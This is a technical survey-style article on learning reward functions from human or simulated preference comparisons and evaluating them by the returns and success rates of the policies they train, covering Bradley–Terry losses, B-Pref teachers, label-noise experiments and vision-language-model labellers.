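# Evaluating Reward Functions Learned from Human Preferences by the Control Policies They Train

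## How a reward function is learned from comparisons and scored by a trained policy

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a control policy, the rule by which a robot or game-playing program picks its actions, when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. A person compares pairs of short behaviour clips and says which is better. A neural network learns from these answers to give each moment of behaviour a number, called the reward, which is then used to train the policy. The broader term, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also covers ratings, corrections and other feedback, and became widely known through the fine-tuning of language models such as ChatGPT.

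A learned reward is hard to judge by inspection because it is a network, not a formula. Experimenters usually test it indirectly, by picking a task that already has a reward, hiding that reward from the learner, training a policy on the learned reward and scoring the policy on the original. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) call this the rollout method in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

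### States, actions, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment over a series of steps. At each step, the agent observes a state, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot or the last few frames of a video game, and takes an action, such as a set of motor commands or a joystick move. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. For a walking robot, the reward might be forward speed minus a penalty for falling over.

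The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *h* steps ahead by γ<sup>*h*</sup>, where the discount factor γ is a number such as 0.99. The policy maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

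All of this requires a reward function. For a robot that scrambles eggs, someone would have to define "well scrambled" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and with a crude formula the robot could score well without doing what anyone wanted.

### The learning loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the missing reward with a network that learns alongside the policy. Their method runs in a cycle:

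1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program cuts short segments out of the stored behaviour and shows them in pairs to a teacher, who prefers one, calls them equally good, or says that they cannot be compared. The program throws away the pairs in the last group.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward network to all the comparisons collected so far.
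4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the rewards that the network predicts. The changed policy supplies the segments for the next round.

The segments in that study lasted one to two seconds, and the hired contractors averaged three to five seconds per answer. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for such methods, used segments of 50 steps for walking tasks and 25 for robot-arm tasks. Christiano and colleagues ran the processes in parallel. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) instead alternated between training the policy for 100,000 steps on a fixed reward and training the reward network on the enlarged set of comparisons, repeating this cycle 500 times.

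The cycle has to repeat because an improving policy reaches situations that no earlier comparison covered, where the network's predictions are unreliable. As a result, the reward changes while the policy is training on it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly from recent behaviour, partly because they handle such changes well. PEBBLE, one of the two methods that Lee and colleagues benchmark, reuses old experience, so it recomputes every stored reward after each refit.

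### From comparisons to a reward

Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards, which are numbers, to answers, which are choices. Nearly all of this work uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ for the predicted rewards summed over segments 1 and 2. The model gives the probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 as

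$$\hat P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_1-\hat R_2)}}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. To fit the network, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu_1 \ln \hat P[1 \succ 2] + \mu_2 \ln \hat P[2 \succ 1] \right)$$

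Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the teacher preferred segment 1, the values are swapped if the teacher preferred segment 2, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

If the predicted rewards sum to 3 for the first segment and 2 for the second, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is 1/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the teacher does prefer the first and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the teacher prefers the second. A tie gives a loss of 0.81, the average of the two. The refit then adjusts the network's weights to raise the sum for the preferred segment and lower the other. The gradient of the loss with respect to each sum is equal in size to the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer, which is 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73 for the reversed one. A surprising label therefore produces a gradient almost three times as large, which helps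 the network learn from its errors but also makes wrong labels damaging.

Comparisons between segments of equal length never fix the zero point of the reward, because sums of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73. The labels also don't record how much better one segment is than the other. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing segments worth 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing segments worth 10 and 100, so the network can learn the size of the difference only from other pairs that happen to fall in between. Each label applies to a whole segment, so the network must infer from many comparisons which steps earned the preference. Researchers set the scale of the reward by hand. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by trial, because the policy's training is very sensitive to this scale.

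In the plain model, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two segments' summed rewards grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random, which replaces $\hat P$ with $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. This raises the loss in the example above only from 0.31 to 0.35. The effect is larger when the gap is wide and the label is reversed. With a gap of 10, the loss for a reversed label falls from about 10 to about 3.

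### Tasks with a known but hidden reward

People designed the method for situations where there is no true reward to score against. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Their evidence of success was a video, which can be convincing but is not precise enough to show whether one method is 5% better than another.

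Benchmark tasks avoid this problem because their designers wrote a reward function, which the experimenter can withhold during training and then use for scoring. The same function can also replace the person giving preferences. A simulated teacher adds up the true reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum, with deliberate errors if the experimenter wants them. This practice continues in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which generates its robot-arm labels from the built-in reward summed over each segment.

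Four families of tasks recur throughout this literature:

- MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and its locomotion tasks have jointed figures such as the one-legged Hopper or the Half-Cheetah learn to move forward.
- The DeepMind Control Suite has similar simulated bodies, among them the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped.
- Meta-World is a set of manipulation tasks in which a simulated robot arm presses a button, opens a drawer or sweeps an object into a hole.
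- Atari games, run through a package called the Arcade Learning Environment, give the agent the screen as its state and have the game score as their true reward.

Hiding the reward from the agent also requires removing other clues about the task from the environment. In the usual version of several MuJoCo tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn something about the task that the comparisons did not teach it. Christiano and colleagues replaced these early endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn like the rest of the reward. Ibarz and colleagues also covered the score on the Atari screen. These changes can alter the task. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agents of Ibarz and colleagues never learned to come up for air because running out of oxygen no longer ended the episode, and the extra time for shooting outweighed the small penalty.

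### Normalised return and success rate

Raw returns differ too much between tasks to average meaningfully, so Lee and colleagues normalise them. They divide the average true return of the policy trained on the learned reward by the average true return of a policy trained on the true reward. If the first policy averages 720 and the second 900, the normalised return is 0.80.

Values above 1 are possible. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, Christiano and colleagues got slightly better results on their MuJoCo tasks than with the true reward. They tentatively suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

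The ratio also depends on where a task's zero lies. Suppose that a robot standing still already collects 300. Measured from there, the policy in the example has achieved 420 of a possible 600, or 0.70 instead of 0.80. For their aggregate results Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem by setting a random policy at 0 and the best return in any of their experiments at 1. They also published raw scores for the same algorithm trained on each kind of reward, from which the simple ratio follows:

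| Game | Score with learned reward | Score with true reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 0.79 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 0.27 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 0.62 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 0.33 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 0.65 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | 1.73 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 1.22 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 0.64 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 0.04 |

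The agents in both columns also learned from recorded human play, and the comparisons used to learn the reward covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. A ratio can be badly misleading when scores can be negative, as in Pong. The human expert averaged −8 there, and a policy that matched the expert would have a "normalised return" of −0.73.

For manipulation tasks, researchers usually report the success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm reaches the goal. A policy that presses the button in 43 of 50 test episodes has a success rate of 86%. *PAWS* (2026) follows the same practice, with success rates for Meta-World and average returns for locomotion. The success rate is easy to read and needs no baseline, but it counts only finished tasks, whereas the simulated teacher in *B-Pref* compares segments by a dense reward, which gives partial credit at every step. A policy can therefore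 collect a fair amount of reward by hovering near the button and still have a success rate of zero. Tests can also differ between papers that use the same task name. The Meta-World tasks in *PAWS*, for example, randomise the goal but show it to the agent, vary the arm's starting position and leave out part of the usual observation.

### Four causes of a poor score

A policy can score badly for reasons other than a flawed learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues separate four causes: the reward network fits the comparisons badly, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, the teacher gave wrong labels, or the teacher wanted something other than what the game score measures. A simulated teacher that makes no errors rules out the last two.

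To check the fit, they plotted learned reward against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. A perfect match would put all the points on a straight line, and with simulated labels most games came reasonably close. The training loss is a less reliable guide. In Enduro, a racing game, the loss was more than four times its theoretical minimum, yet the agent played well. The game awards points continuously, so many pairs of clips differed by a single point. The network detected crashes but not these small differences.

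The agent's own failings are easiest to see when the optimiser, the algorithm that trains the policy, changes. Ibarz and colleagues compared their scores without human demonstrations with those of Christiano and colleagues, who had used a different optimiser. On Enduro the newer agent scored 1,600 and the older one 0, but on Beamrider the newer agent scored 3,000 and the older one 10,000. The optimiser may not explain all of the difference, since the newer agent had 6,800 comparisons and the older one 5,500, and each trained on segments from its own play. But Christiano and colleagues had already attributed the trouble with Enduro to their optimiser, whose random exploration seldom led to passing another car, so the score of 0 is very little evidence about the quality of the reward.

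In the experiments with people, 5 to 10% of the labels were wrong. To isolate the effect of these errors, Ibarz and colleagues had the simulated teacher give wrong answers at set rates. Performance fell only slightly in most games, but it fell a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

The fourth cause is a difference between the teacher's aims and the game score, rather than an error. In Montezuma's Revenge the human teacher marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score does not punish death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout the teacher cared more about hitting the ball than about points, so the agent sometimes dropped a ball to get an easy hit on the restart. A difference in aims can also help. On the four-legged Ant task, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to favour clips in which the robot was upright, and the human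 labels then worked better than the simulated ones.

A normalised return of 0.6 could result from any of these, or from several at once, and returns also vary by chance from run to run. Dividing by the score on the true reward removes some of the optimiser's influence, because a weak optimiser lowers both scores, but it does not remove all of it. Christiano and colleagues found training on a learned reward less stable than training on the true one, so an optimiser that tolerates this instability will get a higher ratio from the same comparisons.

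## Benchmark experiments with simulated teachers

A simulated teacher provides labels instantly and for free, so experimenters can repeat a training run many times with labels whose quality they know exactly.

### Eight MuJoCo tasks

Christiano and colleagues used an error-free simulated teacher on eight MuJoCo tasks: Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Half-Cheetah, Ant, reaching with an arm, and balancing a single and a double pendulum. They trained policies with 350, 700 and 1,400 comparisons and ran each setting five times. They collected a quarter of the comparisons at the start, from an untrained policy, and the rest at a gradually falling rate. For reference, they also trained policies on the true reward.

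With 700 comparisons, agents earned nearly the same average return on all eight tasks as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400, their average return was slightly higher. Atari games were harder. In Beamrider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough to match or approach the performance of agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, the agents came close to that performance but learned more slowly, and in Breakout and Space Invaders they never matched it.

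The result at 1,400 comparisons is odd because the teacher's answers contain less information than the reward used to generate them. Christiano and colleagues' explanation is that the learned reward gives early credit for promising behaviour, which is an example of reward shaping. If a crouch usually comes before a leap, crouches appear mostly in the preferred segments, and the network may assign some of the reward to the crouch. The policy is then rewarded for crouching before it receives any reward for leaping.

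One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues was not satisfied with this. The reviewer expected training on simulated comparisons to do strictly worse than training on the true reward, called the result "highly unexpected" and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Another reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and suspected that people judge clips partly by what is likely to happen next, which would also shape the learned reward. Such judgments can't directly explain the simulated results, because the simulated teacher compares only the rewards within the two segments.

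The learned reward does give strictly worse information than the true reward, but it does not necessarily train a worse policy. An optimiser with a limited number of steps can do better on a reward that is less accurate but easier to optimise. However, the experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. When training on the learned reward, Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varying the actions, to help the policy explore while the reward was changing. They describe this bonus only for the learned reward. If the true-reward policies trained without it, they may have done worse because they explored less.

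Repeating the true-reward runs with the same bonus and reward scaling would test this. If the gap disappeared, exploration would be the likely cause. If it remained, the next step would be to freeze the learned reward and train new policies on it. Shaping should make those policies improve faster early on, and the learned reward should rise shortly before the true reward does. More runs would also help, since a slight advantage across five runs could be due to chance.

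In one of the original experiments, Christiano and colleagues fitted the same kind of network to the true total reward of each segment instead of to comparisons. This network also had to divide a segment's total among its steps, yet it did much worse on the MuJoCo tasks. Dividing credit is therefore not enough by itself to produce the advantage. But they attribute the poor result to the widely varying size of the rewards, which makes totals hard to predict, so the experiment changed more than one thing and does not settle the question.

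### Early episode endings

Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks. When an episode ends as soon as the robot falls, a robot such as Hopper can learn to stay upright even if the learned reward is worthless. Suppose the reward network outputs 0.5 at every step, whatever the robot does. A robot that falls after 40 steps collects 20, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 500. Training therefore favours staying up, and the policy could earn a respectable true return even though the reward network learned nothing from the comparisons.

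If the network output −0.5 instead, the best strategy would be to fall immediately, even though both networks predict every comparison identically. Adding a constant *c* to the reward at every step adds *cL* to the return of an episode with *L* steps. When all episodes are equally long, this changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. But when falling shortens the episode, the score depends on a constant that the comparisons cannot determine.

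The penalty that replaced the endings is part of the true reward, so it could influence the teacher's answers. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues hid the signals for a lost life and the end of a game, so the agent experienced one continuous episode. They also removed the MuJoCo tasks' penalty for large torques, because a person watching a clip cannot see torques. These changes mean that their returns cannot be compared directly with published scores on the standard tasks.

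### PEBBLE and PrefPPO

The policy-gradient algorithms that Christiano and colleagues chose are on-policy: they discard the current policy's behaviour after learning from it, so they need a lot of simulation. *PEBBLE* (2021) uses an off-policy algorithm, which keeps old experience in a store called a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. The method works as follows:

1. Before asking for any comparisons, the agent explores. It receives an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, computed as the logarithm of the distance to the *k*-th nearest visited state. An untrained robot mostly twitches on the floor, and comparing two clips of twitching teaches the reward network very little. Exploration produces more varied clips.
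2. The teacher compares a batch of segments from the stored behaviour, and the program refits the reward network.
3. The program recomputes the reward of every step in the replay buffer with the new network.
4. An algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC) trains the policy on random samples from the buffer, while the agent continues to add new experience. After a set number of steps, the program returns to step 2.

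The relabelling in step 3 makes old experience usable. Without it, SAC would train on rewards from several versions of the network at once, and the same behaviour could have a reward of, for example, 0.2 or 0.7 depending on when it happened.

Lee and colleagues built PrefPPO by reimplementing the 2017 method with a later on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in place of its original optimisers. PrefPPO empties its buffer after each policy update, so it has no old rewards to correct. In their benchmark, they also gave PrefPPO the exploratory pre-training and the same way of selecting comparisons. Their results therefore mainly compare on-policy learning with off-policy learning plus relabelling, and provide little evidence about the value of pre-training.

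### The six teachers of B-Pref

The four tasks in *B-Pref* are Walker and Quadruped from the DeepMind Control Suite and Button Press and Sweep Into from Meta-World. The agent receives joint positions and similar readings rather than images.

A single program with five settings plays all the teachers. It first discards the pair if both segments' total rewards fall below a skip threshold. If the totals differ by less than an equality threshold, it calls the segments equally good. Otherwise it chooses segment 1 with probability

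$$P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_1-G_2)}}, \qquad G_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_{i,t}$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the true reward at step $t$ of segment $i$ and $H$ is the segment's length. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the higher total. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows without limit the teacher always picks the higher total. A γ below 1 gives less weight to the beginning of the segment. Finally, the program reverses its choice with probability ε.

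Each teacher other than Oracle changes one setting:

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always prefers the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs often on close pairs and seldom on clear ones |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of answers at random |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | Calls similar totals a tie |
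| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of the segment |

The paper's appendix lists ε = 0 for the Mistake teacher, which would make it identical to Oracle. The main text has the correct value of 0.1.

With γ = 0.9, the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step carries less than 0.1%. The thresholds for Skip and Equal are each 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of one segment, so they change with the policy's performance. If the policy averages 600 over an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment is worth 30 and the threshold is 3. For a policy early in training that averages 20, the threshold is 0.1.

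Lee and colleagues introduced these moving thresholds because rewards have different scales in different tasks. But they left β fixed at 1, and the same problem applies there. Multiplying all rewards by 10 has exactly the same effect on the formula as multiplying β by 10. Suppose that one task pays up to 1 per step over 50-step segments and another pays up to 10 per step over 25-step segments. The highest possible totals are 50 and 250. For two segments that differ by 2% of the maximum, the gap is 1 in one task and 5 in the other:

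$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1}} = 0.27, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{5}} = 0.007$$

The "same" teacher gets such a pair wrong 27% of the time in one task and 0.7% of the time in the other. The error rate also changes during training, because two clips from early in training may differ by very little in absolute terms. A good result with Stoc on one task and a poor one on another could therefore just reflect different amounts of noise. Reporting the share of wrong answers would reveal this difference in noise, and dividing β by the typical gap between segments would largely remove it.

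### Results by teacher

Lee and colleagues ran each combination ten times and summarised the runs by their interquartile mean. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most settings, with especially large gaps on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, whose labels are all correct, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc.

The two kinds of wrong label cause different problems. Stoc follows the Bradley–Terry model, the same model that the reward network fits. Its errors fall mostly on close pairs and average out with more comparisons. Mistake reverses easy and hard answers at the same rate. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which tests reversal rates of 10% and 15%, points out that no reward function can explain such labels.

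For example, suppose that segment A is better than B, and B is better than C. The Mistake teacher prefers the better segment of any pair 90% of the time. To predict 90%, the Bradley–Terry model needs a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the gap is 2.2 between A and B and also between B and C, then it is 4.4 between A and C, and the model predicts that the teacher will prefer A to C almost 99% of the time. But the teacher still prefers A to C only 90% of the time, so the network can't match all three preference rates, however many comparisons it is trained on.

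Lee and colleagues tried adjusting the loss to allow for wrong labels, but found only marginal gains with Mistake on Walker. They used the correction from the 2017 study, which assumes that 10% of answers are random. Half of random answers are right by chance, so this correction allows for 5% wrong labels, while Mistake produces 10%. A correction matched to Mistake's error rate might have helped more.

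On Quadruped, the harder of the two walking tasks, Equal and Skip led to better policies than Oracle did. Lee and colleagues do not test why, but the labels may explain it. If two segments have total rewards of 20.0 and 20.1, Oracle still picks a winner, and fitting that label pushes the predicted totals apart. Equal labels the pair a tie, which pulls the predicted totals together, so its labels give some information about the size of the difference. Skip removes comparisons between two bad segments, such as two clips of a robot on its back, where the higher total may not reflect anything useful. (The paper's discussion describes Skip as removing similar behaviours, but the published algorithm removes pairs in which both totals are low.) Whatever the reason, a teacher that always picks the higher total does not set an upper limit on what feedback can achieve.

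### What the teachers leave out

The main advantage of these experiments is that researchers can control how the labels are produced. The Oracle and Mistake teachers differ only in the answers that Mistake reverses, so those reversals are the likely cause of any consistent drop in performance. When two methods receive labels from the same teacher, neither can score higher just because its raters were more careful.

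The size of a drop in performance is harder to predict for human teachers. Lee and colleagues did not fit the simulated teacher's settings to human answers, and they acknowledge that no single type of error may match real behaviour. They also changed one setting at a time, whereas a tired person might be short-sighted and careless at once. And the simulated teacher calculates its answers from the simulator's exact reward, including differences too small for a person to see in a video.

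The simulated teachers also favour the learning method in a less obvious way, because teacher and reward network both calculate the value of a segment as the sum of its steps' rewards. A person might instead judge a segment by its worst moment, which a network that adds up steps could not represent properly. Only one of the six teachers, Myopic, tests what happens when the value is not a simple sum, and it does so only by putting extra weight on the ending.

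### Errors that depend on the clips

Researchers still use B-Pref's types of error. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, adapts all five to binary feedback. Other recent tests use higher error rates. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) scores behaviour by its similarity to the preferred examples instead of fitting the Bradley–Terry model. This method held up well at lower error rates, but every method in the paper's tests got worse when 40% of labels were wrong.

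*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) varies which pairs of clips are prone to labeling errors. People are more likely to err when two clips look alike or when an important detail is hard to see. The paper therefore compares uniform errors, which are equally likely for every pair, with eight other types. One type affects pairs of clips with similar states and actions. Another affects pairs for which the reward network predicts nearly equal total rewards, so the affected pairs change as the network learns.

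They tested these errors on RIME, a method that looks for labels that disagree strongly with the network's predictions and then removes or reverses them. The table shows the average true return over five runs at each error rate:

| Task | Where the errors fall | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Uniform | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker | Similar segments | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
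| Walker | Close predicted totals | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| Half-Cheetah | Uniform | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Half-Cheetah | Similar segments | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Half-Cheetah | Close predicted totals | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Quadruped | Uniform | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| Quadruped | Similar segments | 443 | 278 | 214 | 89 |
| Quadruped | Close predicted totals | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |

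The effect is clearest on Half-Cheetah, where errors on pairs with close predicted totals almost stopped learning at the 40% error rate. At 30%, these errors lowered the score by 292 points more than uniform errors did, a difference of more than four times its standard error. This makes sense because RIME does not treat a wrong label as suspicious when the network is unsure about the pair. But on Walker, the same errors did no more harm than uniform ones, and errors on pairs of similar segments did less.

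Li and colleagues also report that at a 10% error rate, their new error types were harder than uniform errors in 83% of cases (20 of 24 averages), counting small gaps as well as large ones. On Quadruped, errors on similar segments lowered the score by 132 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 135. The eight types also share one uniform baseline per task, so a lucky set of five baseline runs would make all eight look harder.

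They also found that methods without any error removal often beat RIME. Among four methods, RIME came first in 6% of cases on Half-Cheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. If all four were equally good, each would come first in 25% of cases, so RIME did badly on Half-Cheetah but better than average on Walker and Quadruped.

### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input, can supply the comparisons in place of a person or a formula. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A program prompts the VLM with two images from the agent's experience and a written description of the goal, extracts a preference from the reply, and adds the labeled pair to the reward network's training data. The true reward is then needed only to score the policy and check the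 labels.

Li and colleagues ran such a check on three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 VL. In CartPole, where the task is to keep a pole upright, the smallest model got 46% of its answers wrong and the largest 0.8%. In the Meta-World soccer task, the rates were 46% and 30%. Most of the CartPole errors were on images that looked alike. With the smallest model's labels, the policy reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 with uniform errors at the same rate. This fits the idea that mistakes on similar images do less damage. For the two larger models, uniform errors gave better returns, but those scores are weak evidence because Li and colleagues ran the larger models with only one seed.

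VLMs also often decline to choose when a comparison is visually difficult. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) selects pairs that the model is more likely to tell apart. It also uses VLM-generated guidance as the reward early in training, then switches to a reward learned from preferences. The paper reports an average success rate of 88.9% on manipulation benchmarks, 23.3 percentage points above the baselines, and also describes training a real robot on three tasks. Since the method changes both the choice of pairs and the early reward, the average does not show how much each contributed.

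In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked whether a VLM should rank several images at once. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rank 3, 4 or 5 images per request for three Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. The reward network then learned from each ranking in one of two ways.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best image from the whole group, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If three images have predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

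$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} = 0.67\times0.73 = 0.49$$

The alternative splits the ranking into all the pairs it implies and fits the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A ranking of three images implies 3 pairs, one of four implies 6, and one of five implies 10.

Katkuri and colleagues compared both with two pairwise methods. One asks the VLM directly which of two images is better. The other, RL-VLM-F, first requests a written analysis and then a choice, so it needs two calls per pair. Each run had 100,000 steps, beginning with 9,000 steps of exploration in the style of PEBBLE. After that came 182 feedback rounds with four groups or pairs of images each, drawn at random from the buffer. The final policy attempted each task 20 times. The table gives the average success rate in percent over five seeds, with its standard error, alongside an oracle baseline that has ground-truth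 information:

| Method | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, *K* = 3 | 74 ± 10.7 | 40 ± 16.4 | 22 ± 5.6 |
| Plackett–Luce, *K* = 4 | 86 ± 3.7 | 48 ± 19.3 | 41 ± 18.4 |
| Plackett–Luce, *K* = 5 | 81 ± 10.2 | 54 ± 13.2 | 26 ± 6.2 |
| Ranking split into pairs, *K* = 3 | 83 ± 3.4 | 44 ± 18.7 | 36 ± 13.2 |
| Ranking split into pairs, *K* = 4 | 84 ± 9.1 | 52 ± 16.0 | 45 ± 8.2 |
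| Ranking split into pairs, *K* = 5 | 89 ± 7.1 | 47 ± 22.0 | 7 ± 4.4 |
| Single pairs | 89 ± 5.1 | 39 ± 20.5 | 38 ± 15.9 |
| RL-VLM-F | 92 ± 4.9 | 39 ± 16.2 | 28 ± 12.3 |
| Oracle | 86 ± 10.4 | 100 ± 0.0 | 88 ± 8.0 |

The experiment does not establish that any of the labelling formats is best. Katkuri and colleagues compared Plackett–Luce with the split rankings at each *K* on each task, using paired t-tests with the seed as the unit. Only one of the nine differences, for Button Press at *K* = 5, had a *p*-value below 0.05, and a Holm correction for the number of tests raised it from 0.045 to 0.405. The wide variation between seeds explains the lack of significant differences. On Door Close, for example, the five runs with single pairs ended at 0, 0, 75, 20 and 100%.

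The paper emphasises that at least one ranking size was competitive on every task, but choosing the best of three sizes after seeing the results gives the ranking method three chances against each pairwise baseline. The ranking method also got far more data per request, since 728 requests at *K* = 4 imply up to 4,368 pairs, compared with at most 728 for single pairs. However, the pairs from rankings overlap heavily, and the extra pairs brought no clear gain.

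The gap between the VLM-based methods and the oracle is easier to see. On Door Close, the oracle succeeded in every test, while no VLM-based method averaged above 54%. On Button Press, the best VLM-based average was 45%, compared with 88% for the oracle. On Drawer Open, one oracle run ended at 45% and pulled the oracle's average down, so the VLM-based methods seem to match it.

These conditions also favour a VLM. Katkuri and colleagues chose tasks whose completion is easy to see, made the robot transparent during training so that it would not block the view, and tried several camera positions. The VLMs they tried had particular trouble with grasping. In preliminary tests on a reaching task, the smaller open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct produced no successful policies.

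## How many comparisons and feedback rounds are needed

With an error-free simulated teacher, a few hundred to 2,000 comparisons are usually enough for a simulated robot to learn to walk from its own joint readings. Researchers have used 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons for robot-arm tasks and several thousand for Atari games. On some walking tasks, newer methods reach more than half of the normal performance with only 50 comparisons. The number needed also depends on what the agent observes, how the comparisons are spread over training and what score counts as good enough.

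### Budgets and scores since 2017

Lee and colleagues published their scores as graphs, but *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) gives numbers for most of the same budgets. It reran the benchmark with PEBBLE and with its own method, REED, which also trains the reward network to predict what follows each action. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) introduced SDP, which pre-trains the reward network on poor behaviour.

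The table shows the scores for different amounts of feedback. Decimals are normalised returns, and the Atari scores are game points from agents that learned without human demonstrations.

| Year of method | Task | Method and source | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Eight MuJoCo tasks | Christiano and colleagues | 700; 1,400 | Nearly equal to true reward; slightly higher |
| 2017 | Beamrider | Christiano and colleagues | 3,300; 5,500 | 10,000; 10,000 |
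| 2017 | Q\*bert | Christiano and colleagues | 3,300; 5,500 | 5,000; 13,000 |
| 2018 | Beamrider | Ibarz and colleagues | 3,400; 6,800 | 4,000; 3,000 |
| 2018 | Q\*bert | Ibarz and colleagues | 3,400; 6,800 | 7,800; 5,800 |
| 2018 | Breakout | Ibarz and colleagues | 3,400; 6,800 | 40; 100 |
| 2021 | Walker | PEBBLE, rerun by Metcalf and colleagues | 500; 1,000 | 0.74; 0.85 |
| 2021 | Quadruped | PEBBLE, same rerun | 500; 1,000; 2,000 | 0.56; 0.86; 0.94 |
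| 2021 | Button Press | PEBBLE, same rerun | 10,000; 20,000 | 0.66; 0.72 |
| 2021 | Sweep Into | PEBBLE, same rerun | 10,000; 20,000 | 0.28; 0.53 |
| 2023 | Walker | REED, Metcalf and colleagues | 50; 500 | 0.62; 0.90 |
| 2023 | Cheetah | REED, same study | 50; 500 | 0.70; 0.94 |
| 2023 | Button Press | REED, same study | 2,500; 10,000 | 0.49; 0.65 |
| 2023 | Sweep Into | REED, same study | 2,500; 10,000 | 0.21; 0.47 |
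| 2025 | Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | SDP, Muslimani and Taylor | As few as 60 ratings | Final return comparable to true reward |
| 2026 | Drawer Open; Door Close; Button Press | Single pairs labelled by a VLM, Katkuri and colleagues | 728 | 89%; 39%; 38% success |

Metcalf and colleagues average the normalised return over the whole training run, so their scores also penalise slow learning. A policy that received no reward for the first half of training and then matched the true-reward policy would score 0.5. The SDP row describes final performance, and its 60 answers were numerical ratings of single segments. A rating measures how good a segment is, so 60 ratings can contain much more information than 60 comparisons.

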